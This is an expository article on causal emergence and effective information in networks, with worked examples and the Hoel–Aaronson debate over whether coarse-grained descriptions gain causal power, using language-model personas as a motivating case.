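# Causal emergence measures and levels of description in neural networks

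## Levels of description and the tools for comparing them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. There are several ways to describe what the model is doing at a given moment. One description lists its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons hold as it processes the text. Another lists the tokens that have gone in and come out. A third names its persona, the character it presents, such as a patient tutor or a surly pirate. Can one of these descriptions carry more causal information than another? For example, could "it is playing a pirate" specify what the model does next, and what would have made it do otherwise, better than the full list of activations could?

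In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) compared detailed and coarse descriptions of small simulated networks using effective information, a measure of causal influence. The coarse description sometimes scored higher, even though a detailed description, such as a list of a neural network's activations, seems to leave nothing out. They called this gain causal emergence.

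The term "causal emergence" is easy to confuse with "emergent abilities", which are skills, such as adding long numbers, that small language models lack and that appear rather suddenly in larger ones. Claims about emergent abilities compare models of different sizes on the same test, whereas claims about causal emergence compare two descriptions of a single model. A larger model could gain the ability to do arithmetic without any coarse description of it scoring higher than its activations, and a toy system with four states and no skills can show causal emergence. The word "scale" adds to the confusion because it means model size in discussions of abilities and level of description in Hoel's papers.

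Both uses belong to a larger family of definitions of emergence. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) notes that there are many and settles on novelty, meaning that a property of a whole is emergent if the parts do not have it. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. Causal emergence in Hoel's sense is narrower, since it requires a higher score on a stated measure. *Reconciling emergences*, by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, instead uses "causal emergence" for a relation between the dynamics of a system's parts and some large-scale feature of the system, and this definition does not reduce to Hoel's.

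### Microstates, macrostates and coarse-graining

Two artificial neurons, A and B, each either silent (0) or firing (1), have four possible joint states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. These are the microstates, the states in the most detailed description in use. An observer who cares only whether both neurons fire at once could call 11 "on" and the other three "off". "On" and "off" are macrostates, groups of microstates that the observer treats as one. The rule that assigns microstates to macrostates is called a coarse-graining, and it must assign every microstate to exactly one macrostate.

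*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes temperature as a macrostate of moving molecules, and a nerve impulse as a macrostate of the ion channels that open in the cell's membrane. Another of Hoel's examples, in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, describes a group of ten neurons only by how many fire. Ten neurons have 1,024 firing patterns but only eleven possible counts, and a count of six covers 210 patterns.

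*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) states that the analysis starts from a chosen microscale, which need not be fundamental physics. For a language model, an analyst could start from tokens, activations or single artificial neurons. A description in terms of a persona might score higher on a measure of causation than one of these baselines but lower than another.

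The choice of grouping is just as open. There are 15 ways to group four states, counting the one that leaves every state separate, and more than ten billion ways to group sixteen. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, notes that most possible groupings describe a system's workings poorly, such as lumping a computer's logic gates together at random. The 2013 paper, reprinted as a chapter of Hoel's thesis, also ruled out some groupings. It allowed the on/off rule above but not the rule that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, which amounts to tracking A and ignoring B. That rule depends on knowing which neuron is which, and a coarse description was supposed to discard that information. By 2016 Hoel had allowed models that leave out a neuron altogether, which expanded the set of permitted groupings.

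### Supervenience, and why a macro advantage is surprising

The two-neuron system cannot change from "off" to "on" unless at least one neuron changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) summarises it with the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" and illustrates it with a perfect forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule. The copy has a different history and a lower price, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because those supervene on the molecules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* states the relation in terms of sameness. Sameness at the lower level guarantees sameness at the higher one, so the microstate determines the macrostate.

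The reverse does not hold. A change from 01 to 10 is a change of microstate that leaves the macrostate at "off".

The order of the levels is not obvious in a language model. Once training has fixed the model's weights, two runs on the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from rounding errors. The activations therefore supervene on the tokens, even though the list of activations is far longer. If a persona is some pattern in the activations, it supervenes on both the activations and the tokens.

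Supervenience seems to rule out any advantage for macro descriptions, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate and so make every prediction that the macrostate allows. The usual conclusion, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes as a null hypothesis, is that coarse descriptions are useful only because people and computers have limited capacity. Compression can preserve or lose information, but it can't add any.

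The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a related argument about causes, which Onnis (2023) sets out in *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*. Kim assumes that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose that a decision, which supervenes on a brain state, causes an arm to move. The brain state is also sufficient for the movement, so the movement has two complete causes. Kim finds that unacceptable and concludes that the decision either is the brain state or causes nothing. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, the thesis that contains the 2013 paper, observes that the argument extends to every level that supervenes on another, including those that separate sciences study.

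Kim's argument gets its force from a principle he named Alexander's Dictum, after the philosopher Samuel Alexander: "To be real is to have causal powers." By this principle, a persona is real if it has causal power of its own, and only a convenient way of speaking if it has none beyond that of the activations.

Not everyone accepts the principle. Onnis finds it reasonable but lists other tests of reality, such as being indispensable to a scientific theory.

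Hoel answers the puzzle by distinguishing causation from prediction. In *Quantifying emergent complexity* he considers a thermostat in a room. The positions and speeds of all the air particles would be enough to predict that the thermostat reads 20°C. But that exact arrangement was not necessary for the reading, because countless others would have produced it too, whereas the room's temperature was necessary. Hoel told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". In the same article, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found little in Hoel's case that the most orthodox reductionist would dispute, since everyone agrees that higher levels help with prediction and explanation. They disagree about whether a high score reflects causal power in the system or usefulness to whoever is describing it, and settling that requires examining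 how the scores work.

### Entropy and mutual information

The scores are in bits, the unit of information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely states has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A variable whose value is certain has 0 bits.

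Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

Let $X$ be the position of a light switch, up or down with equal probability, and let $Y$ be the lamp, on or off. If the switch works every time, a look at the lamp settles the position of the switch. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose that the switch works 80% of the time and that otherwise the lamp does the opposite of what it should. Someone who sees the lamp on can be only 80% sure that the switch is up. The remaining uncertainty is

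$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

which leaves a mutual information of about 0.28 bits. An 80% reliable switch thus transmits much less than 80% of a bit. At 50% the lamp is independent of the switch and the mutual information is zero.

The score depends on the number of alternatives as well as on reliability. Hoel compares a perfect light switch with a perfect dial that has 256 positions, each with its own brightness. The switch scores 1 bit and the dial scores 8, because the dial has more alternatives to tell apart. This puts coarse descriptions at a disadvantage, since grouping four states into two lowers the highest possible score from 2 bits to 1. A macro description can score higher only if it makes better use of its smaller range, either because its transitions are less random than those underneath or because fewer of its states lead to the same next state.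 The second can happen even in a system with no randomness.

Mutual information also depends on how often each value occurs. If the perfect switch is up nine times out of ten, $H(X)$ and the mutual information both drop to 0.47 bits, though the wiring has not changed. A measure meant to describe the wiring has to set those frequencies by some rule.

### Transition matrices and the do-operator

A transition matrix lists, for each present state of a system, the probability of each next state. Hoel uses a four-state example that fits the two neurons:

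| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. From any of the first three states, the system moves at random to one of those three, and if it is in state 11, it stays there.

If we fill in such a table by counting what happens as the system runs, we can mistake a correlation for a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the standard example of a barometer, whose mercury falls when air pressure drops, shortly before a storm arrives. The falling mercury is a very good sign of a storm but has no influence on it. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) describes building an airtight box around the barometer and forcing the instrument to show a particular pressure, which nobody would expect to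 bring rain.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from forcing it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone observes that $X$ has the value $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability when someone forces $X$ to that value. The do-operator cuts the links from $X$'s usual causes to $X$ and leaves the system's other causal links unchanged. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through a simple example, in which a hidden cause $U$ switches on both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ has no effect on $Y$. If $U$ is on one time in five, then $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ is 1, because $X$ is on only when $U$ is, and $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is 0.2, because forcing $X$ on does not affect $U$.

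The same mistake is easy to make with language models. A prompt that asks the model to talk like a pirate changes many activations as well as the next word, so an activation that is always high when the model writes "Arr" may have no part in producing it. An experimenter can check by overwriting that one activation and leaving everything else alone.

Intervening also shows how a system behaves in states it rarely or never enters by itself. Hoel uses the example of a unit that copies its own value from one moment to the next. If the unit has always been at 1, you can't tell from its past behaviour whether it copies its value or is stuck at 1. Setting it to 0 and observing its next value shows which it is.

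The 2013 paper therefore builds its transition matrix by setting the system to every microstate in turn, with equal probability, and recording what follows. Setting a macrostate takes one more step, since nobody can switch the neurons to "off" without choosing 00, 01 or 10. Hoel and his colleagues average over the choices:

$$do(S_M = s_M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} do(S_m = s_{m,i}),$$

where $n$ is the number of microstates $s_{m,i}$ in the macrostate $s_M$. Applied to the table above, this gives a macro matrix with no randomness in it: "off" always leads to "off", and "on" always leads to "on".

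In this example the averaging is harmless because the three "off" rows are identical. Suppose instead that 01 led to 11 half the time. The averaged "off" would then lead to "on" with probability 1/6, while an observer who saw the system only in 01 would estimate 1/2. The averaging also changes how often the experimenter visits each microstate. The state 11 comes up a quarter of the time when the four microstates are equally likely, but half the time when "on" and "off" are equally likely.

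## Effective information and how a coarser description can score higher

Effective information (EI) fixes those frequencies by having an experimenter set the system's present state at random, with every state equally likely. EI is the mutual information between that state and the next one. Hoel compares the procedure to a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

Effective information (EI) began as a tool for studying brains. In *Measuring information integration* (2003), Tononi and Sporns used the causal influence of one part of a network of neurons on another to measure how well the network integrates information. They divided a group of elements into two parts, A and B, fed random noise into A's outgoing connections and measured how varied B's states became. Because B cannot influence the noise, any information that A and B share must come from A's effects on B,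 as Tononi explained in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). He and Sporns defined integrated information, written Φ, as the smallest amount of EI that two complementary parts can exchange, and Φ became the central quantity in Tononi's theory of consciousness.

Ten years later Hoel and colleagues applied EI to a whole system, comparing its state now with its state one step later. For a system with $n$ states, let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that state $i$ leads to state $j$, and let $\bar p_j$ be the average of column $j$ in the transition matrix. That average is how often state $j$ comes next if the experimenter sets the present state at random. Then

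$$EI = I(X_t;X_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}, \qquad \text{with } P(X_t=i)=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the distribution of next states after state $i$ with the distribution after a randomly chosen state, and it is zero if the two are the same. Hoel calls it the effect information of state $i$. EI is the average effect information over all states.

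A primer published on Hoel's blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, describes a faulty lamp that flickers off 20% of the time when the switch is up and stays off when the switch is down. If the switch is set at random, the lamp is on 40% of the time. Setting it to "up" raises that probability to 80%, which gives 0.48 bits of effect information. Setting it to "down" lowers the probability to zero, which gives 0.74 bits. The EI is the average, 0.61 bits. The 80% reliable switch in the previous section, which could fail in either position, scored only 0.28 bits.

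### Determinism and degeneracy

A form that is easier to calculate by hand appears in Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks*. Write $p_i$ for row $i$ of the matrix and $\bar p$ for the average of all the rows. Then

$$EI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i).$$

Two things can therefore lower the score. The rows may have high entropy, so that the next state is uncertain even to someone who knows the present one. Or the average row may have low entropy, which happens when the system ends up in the same few states wherever it starts. Hoel and colleagues turn these into two coefficients that run from 0 to 1:

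$$\text{determinism} = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 n}, \qquad \text{degeneracy} = 1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log_2 n}.$$

Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the size of the system gives back the original quantity:

$$EI = (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})\times\log_2 n.$$

They call the difference in brackets effectiveness. It is 1 only if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to.

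A system of four states has an EI of at most 2 bits, which it reaches if each state leads to a different one. If every state leads to any of the four with equal probability, determinism is 0 and so is EI. If all four states lead to the same one, determinism is 1, but degeneracy is also 1, so EI is again 0. In the last two cases, setting the system's current state doesn't change the probabilities of its next state.

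Despite its name, the degeneracy coefficient counts only the convergence that noise doesn't account for. In the purely random system, all states have the same effects, but the coefficient is 0 because the next states are spread evenly.

### Building the macro matrix

To score a coarse description, one needs a transition matrix between macrostates. The micro matrix supplies it in two steps. Suppose that macrostate $A$ contains $|A|$ microstates. The probability that $A$ leads to macrostate $B$ is

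$$P_{AB} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\;\sum_{j\in B}p_{ij}.$$

The inner sum adds up the columns of $B$, since ending in any microstate of $B$ counts as ending in $B$. The outer sum averages over microstates, as described in the previous section. Once the macro matrix is complete, the experimenter starts again with the macrostates equally likely and uses the same formula for EI.

Grouping 00, 01 and 10 as "off" in the previous section's two-neuron table raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. The source of this gain is easier to see in slightly larger systems.

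### Two systems with eight states

Hoel's 2017 paper contains a noisy system of eight states, with matrix $N$, in which states 1 to 7 move at random among themselves and state 8 stays where it is. In the degenerate system, with matrix $D$, states 1 to 7 always go to state 1, and state 8 stays where it is.

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac17&\tfrac17&\cdots&\tfrac17&0\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots&\vdots\\ \tfrac17&\tfrac17&\cdots&\tfrac17&0\\ 0&0&\cdots&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\cdots&0&0\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots&\vdots\\ 1&0&\cdots&0&0\\ 0&0&\cdots&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

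In the noisy system, each of the first seven rows has an entropy of $\log_2 7\approx 2.81$ bits and the last has an entropy of 0, so the average is $\tfrac78\times 2.81\approx 2.46$ bits. Every column adds up to 1, so the average row is uniform, with an entropy of 3 bits. The EI is therefore $3-2.46\approx 0.54$ bits (Hoel reports 0.55). Determinism is 0.18 and degeneracy is 0.

In the degenerate system every row has an entropy of zero. The average row puts 7/8 on state 1 and 1/8 on state 8, and its entropy is

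$$\tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87+\tfrac18\log_2 8\approx 0.17+0.375\approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

Determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.82.

The two results are exactly equal because, in both systems, someone who sees the next state learns only whether the present state was state 8. When all eight states are equally likely, the answer is yes one time in eight, and a yes-or-no question with those odds has an entropy of 0.54 bits.

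We can group states 1 to 7 as "low" and call state 8 "high". Averaging the first seven rows and adding the first seven columns together gives the row (1, 0). The last row becomes (0, 1). Both systems therefore have the same macro matrix, in which "low" always leads to "low" and "high" to "high". Determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and $\log_2 2$ is 1, so EI is 1 bit.

| | Noisy system | Degenerate system |
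|---|---|---|
| Determinism, eight states | 0.18 | 1 |
| Degeneracy, eight states | 0 | 0.82 |
| EI, eight states | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EI, grouped as 1–7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| EI, grouped as 1–4 and 5–8 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The last row of the table groups state 8 with states 5, 6 and 7. This grouping scores far lower than the eight separate states because it blurs the only distinction that either system preserves.

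The macro description wins even though grouping lowers the largest possible score from 3 bits to 1. Hoel and colleagues split the change in EI into a loss from the smaller number of states, here 0.36 bits, and a gain from higher effectiveness, here 0.82 bits. More generally, a macro description scores higher whenever effectiveness rises by a larger factor than $\log_2 n$ falls. In these systems $\log_2 n$ falls by a factor of 3 and effectiveness rises by a factor of about 5.5. (The 2017 paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

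As with state 11 in the two-neuron table, grouping changes how often the experimenter visits state 8, here from one time in eight to half the time. The yes-or-no question now has even odds, so its answer provides one full bit of information.

The gap between micro and macro EI widens as the group of scrambled states grows. With 1,023 states moving at random among themselves and one staying put, the micro EI falls to about 0.01 bits while the macro EI remains 1 bit. Hoel notes that the gain cannot exceed $\log_2 m$, where $m$ is the number of macrostates.

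The microstates in a group do not have to behave alike. Hoel gives a version of the noisy system in which each of the first seven states has its own transition probabilities, though none ever leads to state 8. These differences raise the micro EI to 0.81 bits, but grouping the states into "low" and "high" still gives an EI of 1 bit.

### Logic gates and neurons

The 2013 paper supported its argument with small circuits of logic gates, elements that compute a 0 or a 1 from their inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a COPY gate repeats its single input. For each circuit, Hoel and colleagues worked out the full micro matrix and compared it with coarse descriptions.

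| Circuit | Micro EI (maximum) | Macro EI (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates | 1.15 (4) | 1.55 (2) |
| Six reliable AND gates | 2.43 (6) | 3 (3) |
| Two elements that fire in bursts | 1.38 (4) | 2 (2) |
| Nine neuron-like elements | 0.59 (18) | 3.51 (4.75) |
| XOR circuit of nine gates | 7.43 (9) | 2 (4) |

The four noisy AND gates form two pairs, and the macro description calls a pair "on" if both of its gates are at 1 and "off" otherwise. Determinism rises from 0.34 in the micro description to 0.78 in the macro description. This accounts for 91% of the gain in effectiveness, and lower degeneracy accounts for the other 9%. The improvement also appears in individual states. The microstate in which only the last gate is at 1 has an effect information of 0.43 bits, while the macrostate that contains it, with both pairs off, has 1.35 bits.

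The six AND gates are noiseless and form three pairs in a ring, with both gates in a pair taking their inputs from the pair before. The two gates therefore always agree after an update, so only 8 of the circuit's 64 states can follow from another state. A pair turns on only when both gates in the previous pair were on, which happens one time in four if all microstates are equally likely, so each link in the ring carries 0.81 bits. If each pair is treated as a single on/off element, it becomes a COPY gate whose two states are equally likely, and each link carries 1 bit.

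Grouping can also be done over time. Hoel and colleagues describe two elements, A and B, that respond only to a burst of two spikes in a row, and respond with a burst of their own. An experimenter who looks one time step ahead sees almost no effect, and EI is 0.16 bits. Over two steps, EI rises to 1.38 bits, since a burst takes two steps to arrive. If the experimenter then calls two spikes in a row "on" and every other pattern "off", the system becomes fully predictable and scores its maximum of 2 bits. The first gain comes from choosing the right interval, and the remaining 0.62 bits come from grouping the patterns.

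The example with nine neuron-like elements groups them in both space and time. The elements fire spontaneously with probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55 and belong to three groups of three. If a whole group is silent for two steps, it stays silent for the next two unless another group sends it a burst. The macro description has one element per group, with three possible states: inhibited, receptive and bursting. Hoel and colleagues liken these elements to minicolumns, small vertical clusters of neurons in the cortex. This example has the largest gain of all, 2.92 bits, but also the noisiest micro baseline. The circuit has $2^{18}$ microstates over two time steps, too many to try every grouping, so Hoel and colleagues assumed from the smaller examples that this grouping was the best one.

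That problem gets worse quickly as the number of elements grows. Even when the search covers only groupings that merge whole elements, one binary element requires 1 calculation, two require 5, three require 27 and four require 180.

Grouping lowers EI in the XOR circuit, where nine smaller noiseless gates together act as one XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their degeneracy is only 0.17, so a coarse description has little to remove. Grouping them into four binary macro elements lowers EI by 5.43 bits. A drop was certain even without calculating the macro matrix, because four binary elements can never score more than 4 bits and the micro level scores 7.43. Hoel and colleagues add that real gates consist of many noisy analogue parts. The gate-level description could therefore score higher than a description of those parts, even though no coarser grouping of the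 gates scores higher still.

Hoel and colleagues accepted Kim's view that an event should not have two complete causes at different levels, and they took the level with the highest EI to be the level where causation happens. If that level is coarse, it excludes the detailed level as a cause, which is the opposite of Kim's conclusion. In his 2025 theory, Hoel drops this rule and spreads causal contributions over many levels. Hoel and colleagues also expected other measures that depend on determinism, degeneracy and the number of states to be higher at a macro level in some cases, and *Consilience in Causation* later reported that several are.

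### Macro descriptions as codes

Compression cannot add information, so a macro description that scores higher must be more than a compressed copy. In the published version of *When the map is better than the territory* (2017), Hoel argues that such a description works like a code for sending messages over a noisy channel.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, described a communication channel by the probability of each output for each input. A transition matrix is a table of the same kind, with interventions as the inputs and their effects as the outputs. The table is fixed, but the sender can decide how often to use each input, and some choices get more information through than others. The channel capacity is the most that any choice achieves:

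$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Up to this rate, a sender with a good enough code can transmit with as few errors as desired. Such codes use only some of the possible signals, so that noise can garble a message without turning it into a different one.

Hoel's example is the two-neuron table, in which 00, 01 and 10 scramble into one another and 11 stays as it is. Suppose a sender uses the four states as separate symbols to transmit a twelve-bit message. This takes six steps at 2 bits each, but on average 1.19 of those 2 bits are lost, so the receiver will probably get much of the message wrong. If the sender instead lets any of the three scrambled states stand for 0 and lets 11 stand for 1, the message takes twelve steps and arrives without error. This second code is the same as the grouping into "off" and "on". It carries 1 bit per step, which is the capacity of the channel, while the four-symbol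 code carries 0.81.

The analogy fits noise better than it fits degeneracy. A system without randomness has no errors to correct, and grouping states helps because the interventions no longer distinguish between states that lead to the same outcome.

Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any description of it reaches. It resembles channel capacity, but with a restricted choice of input frequencies. Channel capacity allows any frequencies, while a coarse-graining into $m$ macrostates must give each macrostate a probability of $1/m$, divided equally among its microstates. Causal capacity can therefore be lower than channel capacity, but never higher, because a macro score includes only information that passes through the micro matrix under some choice of input frequencies, and merging the outputs afterwards can only lose some.

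It follows that some systems cannot show causal emergence. If every row of the matrix contains the same probabilities in some order, and all the columns have the same sum, then using the inputs equally often already achieves the channel capacity, so no grouping can do better. A macro description can gain by avoiding noise or degeneracy only if it is uneven. Consider four states in a ring, each of which either stays put or moves one place on, with equal probability. The noise reduces effective information from the 2 possible bits to 1, and grouping the states into two neighbouring pairs reduces it further, to 0.19 bits.

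Another of Hoel's eight-state systems shows the gap between the two capacities. States 1 to 6 each jump at random to any of the eight states, while 7 and 8 stay where they are. With all eight equally likely, EI is 0.63 bits. Hoel leaves the six random states out of the model, which counts as a macro description in his broader sense because it has fewer states, and EI rises to 1 bit. Grouping the six into a single macrostate instead gives three macrostates and an EI of 1.21 bits. The channel capacity is 1.25 bits, which a sender would reach by using the random states about 21% of the time and splitting the rest between 7 and 8. Neither model allows that, since leaving the random states out sets their share at zero and grouping them sets it at a third.

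Allowing more kinds of simplification makes more sets of frequencies possible. Hoel searched numerically for the channel capacity of an eight-element system, starting from millions of random input distributions. He then compared it with the EI of models in which he grouped elements, held one at a fixed value, or hid one but let it respond to interventions (black-boxing). The best EI came closer to the channel capacity as he allowed more of these simplifications.

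Hoel prefers not to dictate which moves are legitimate, and critics see a problem in that freedom. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, challenges the claim that gains in effective information from coarser descriptions refute reductionism. *Causal Emergence* (2022) traces ambiguities in the resulting macro interventions to the averaging and the uniform distribution.

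## Does the gain come from the system or from the choice of intervention and grouping?

In the eight-state systems of the previous section, the experimenter sets each state with probability 1/8 when scoring the detailed description. When scoring the grouped one, the experimenter sets state 8 with probability 1/2 and each of the seven states in "low" with probability 1/14. The probabilities differ because EI requires a uniform distribution at whichever level is being scored, and a uniform distribution over macrostates is usually not uniform over microstates, because some macrostates contain more microstates than others. The comparison therefore changes both the description and the experiment, and either change could produce the higher score. Aaronson based his 2017 objection on this difference. He thought the gain came down to "a normalization issue" and wanted the frequencies of the macrostates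 to follow from the frequencies of the microstates.

### Giving both levels the same distribution

Let $X$ be the present microstate and $Y$ the next one, and let $U$ and $V$ be the macrostates that contain them. Suppose that the experimenter picks some distribution for $X$, which also settles how often each $U$ occurs. Since $X$ determines $U$, and $Y$ determines $V$, the information that the present microstate carries about the next one splits into three parts:

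$$I(X;Y)=I(U;V)+I(X;V\mid U)+I(X;Y\mid V).$$

The term $I(U;V)$ is the score of the macro description. The term $I(X;V\mid U)$ is what the exact present microstate adds to a prediction of the next macrostate, for someone who already knows the present macrostate. The term $I(X;Y\mid V)$ is what the present microstate reveals about which microstate within the next macrostate will occur. None of the three can be negative, so

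$$I(U;V)\le I(X;Y).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. It holds for every transition matrix, every grouping and every distribution of $X$. If both levels share a distribution, a macro description carries at most as much information as the detailed one.

For $I(U;V)$ to match Hoel's macro score, the microstates inside each group must be equally likely, because his rule averages over them evenly. Two distributions that meet this condition are the uniform one over microstates and the uniform one over macrostates. Both the noisy and the degenerate eight-state systems give these scores:

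| How the experimenter sets the present state | Eight separate states | Grouped as 1–7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every microstate equally likely | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Every macrostate equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions score the same in each row. Hoel's result comes from comparing the 0.54 in the upper row with the 1 in the lower row. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Hoel agreed that the detailed description scores 1 bit if the experimenter uses the macro distribution.

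The same algebra locates the source of any gain. Write "micro" for quantities computed with all microstates equally likely and "macro" for those computed with all macrostates equally likely. The difference between the macro and micro EI is then

$$\big[I_{\text{macro}}(U;V)-I_{\text{micro}}(U;V)\big]-\big[I_{\text{micro}}(X;V\mid U)+I_{\text{micro}}(X;Y\mid V)\big].$$

The second bracket is the information that grouping throws away, and it is never negative. A positive difference therefore has to come from the first bracket, which compares the same macro description under two sets of frequencies. The gain for the four noisy AND gates in the 2013 paper also comes from this change in frequencies. The state with all four gates at 1 comes up one time in sixteen when the experimenter chooses evenly among microstates, and one time in four when the experimenter chooses evenly among the macrostates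 of the two pairs.

### The gain as a matter of group sizes

In the simplest systems, the gain depends only on the sizes of the groups. Suppose the microstates fall into $K$ groups, with group $k$ containing a share $q_k$ of all the microstates. Suppose also that microstates in the same group have the same transition probabilities, and that the system never leaves the group it starts in.

At the micro level, the next state reveals which group the system started in, and nothing more, since the members of a group behave identically. The EI is therefore the uncertainty about the group, which is $H(q)=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$. At the macro level each group leads to itself with certainty and the groups are equally likely, so the EI is $\log_2 K$. The gain is

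$$\text{gain}=\log_2 K-H(q).$$

Grouping the states into seven and one gives a gain of $1-0.54=0.46$ bits. In the two-neuron system, groups of three and one give a gain of $1-0.81=0.19$ bits. Two groups of four give no gain, because $H(q)$ is then 1 bit. The formula also holds if the groups lead to each other instead of to themselves, as long as no two lead to the same group.

The formula has no term for noise or degeneracy, which explains why the noisy and the degenerate systems gained the same amount. The gain shrinks if the members of a group behave differently. In Hoel's variant of the noisy system, each of the first seven states has its own transition probabilities. Grouping these states discards the 0.27 bits carried by their differences, so the gain falls from 0.46 to 0.19 bits.

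Replacing state 8 with seven states that scramble among themselves therefore removes the gain without changing the macro description. "High" still always leads to "high", but the two groups are now the same size, so the micro level also scores 1 bit. A commenter called Will made this point on Aaronson's blog using the example of a cup of hot tea and a jug of cold milk. He imagined adding them to a system that shows causal emergence and mixing them just enough in each macrostate to give every macrostate the same number of microstates. The tea has no influence on the rest of the system, yet the macro level loses its advantage.

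Once someone has fixed a list of microstates and chosen to intervene uniformly on them, the transition matrix determines which groupings gain and by how much. But changing the list can change these results even when the macrostates behave the same way.

### Hoel's reply

Hoel replied in the comments and at greater length on The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that the data-processing inequality applies to a message that has already arrived, which no processing can improve. In his channel analogy, interventions are inputs, and a better choice of inputs can get more information through. A later post on the same site, about his published second theory, still describes macroscales as encodings that add error correction to a system's causal relationships.

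Choosing better inputs raises the score, as the lower row of the table shows, but the inequality covers inputs as well as outputs. An experimenter who sets the system to "low" must put it into one of states 1 to 7, so the macro intervention acts through the micro channel. The resulting 1 bit is what the micro matrix transmits when state 8 comes up half the time. An experimenter could choose those frequencies for the eight microstates without defining any macrostates, though the coding analogy shows that grouping is a good way to find them.

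Hoel also argues that if the macro distribution had to follow from a uniform micro distribution, an experimenter could not measure a light switch's influence on a lamp without counting how many arrangements of atoms make up "up" and "down". The score would then depend on those counts, which have nothing to do with the wiring. This is a real problem, because if "up" had seven times as many microstates as "down", a perfect switch would score 0.54 bits instead of 1.

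Only one of the table's two rows requires counting the atoms' arrangements, however. If the macrostates are equally likely in both tests, the light switch scores 1 bit without a count. Hoel also rejects this option, because it treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale. But his own measure of causal emergence requires the count too, because by the formula above, the advantage of "up" and "down" over the atoms depends on the group sizes.

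Hoel also considers a system with four elements, A, B, C and D, and a macro model that leaves D out. If both levels must use the same interventions, he writes, the experimenter has to leave D out at the micro level too, and the result is no longer the micro description. But a shared intervention distribution restricts only what the experimenter does. The micro description can still include D while the experimenter holds it at one value, and it will then do at least as well as the description without D.

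Hoel's last defence is that the uniform distribution lets EI split into determinism and degeneracy. This makes EI convenient, but it does not show that comparing two different uniform distributions is fair. Hoel concedes part of this, writing that nobody has proved EI to be the unique or best measure of causation. He considers the lack of proof a stronger criticism than Aaronson's.

Comolatti and Hoel tested whether the effect depends on the uniform distribution. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, they replaced it with the state frequencies that a system produces by itself. Average EI then equals ordinary mutual information, and it was the only measure that showed no causal emergence. They add that some individual transitions still had higher effect information at the macro level, and that mutual information isn't traditionally a measure of causation. The gains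 for individual transitions are compatible with the inequality, because a group can score higher than its weakest member but not higher than the weighted average of its members. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which presents Hoel's second theory, grants that the first theory needed the uniform distribution and claims that the new one does not.

In a late comment, Aaronson called the comparison an "unholy hybrid". It would be sensible to use either the frequencies that occur in nature or the best ones an experimenter could choose, if the same rule applied to both levels. Hoel lets the experimenter choose at the macro level but imposes a uniform distribution that no experimenter with that freedom would use at the micro level.

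### Merging states that do different things

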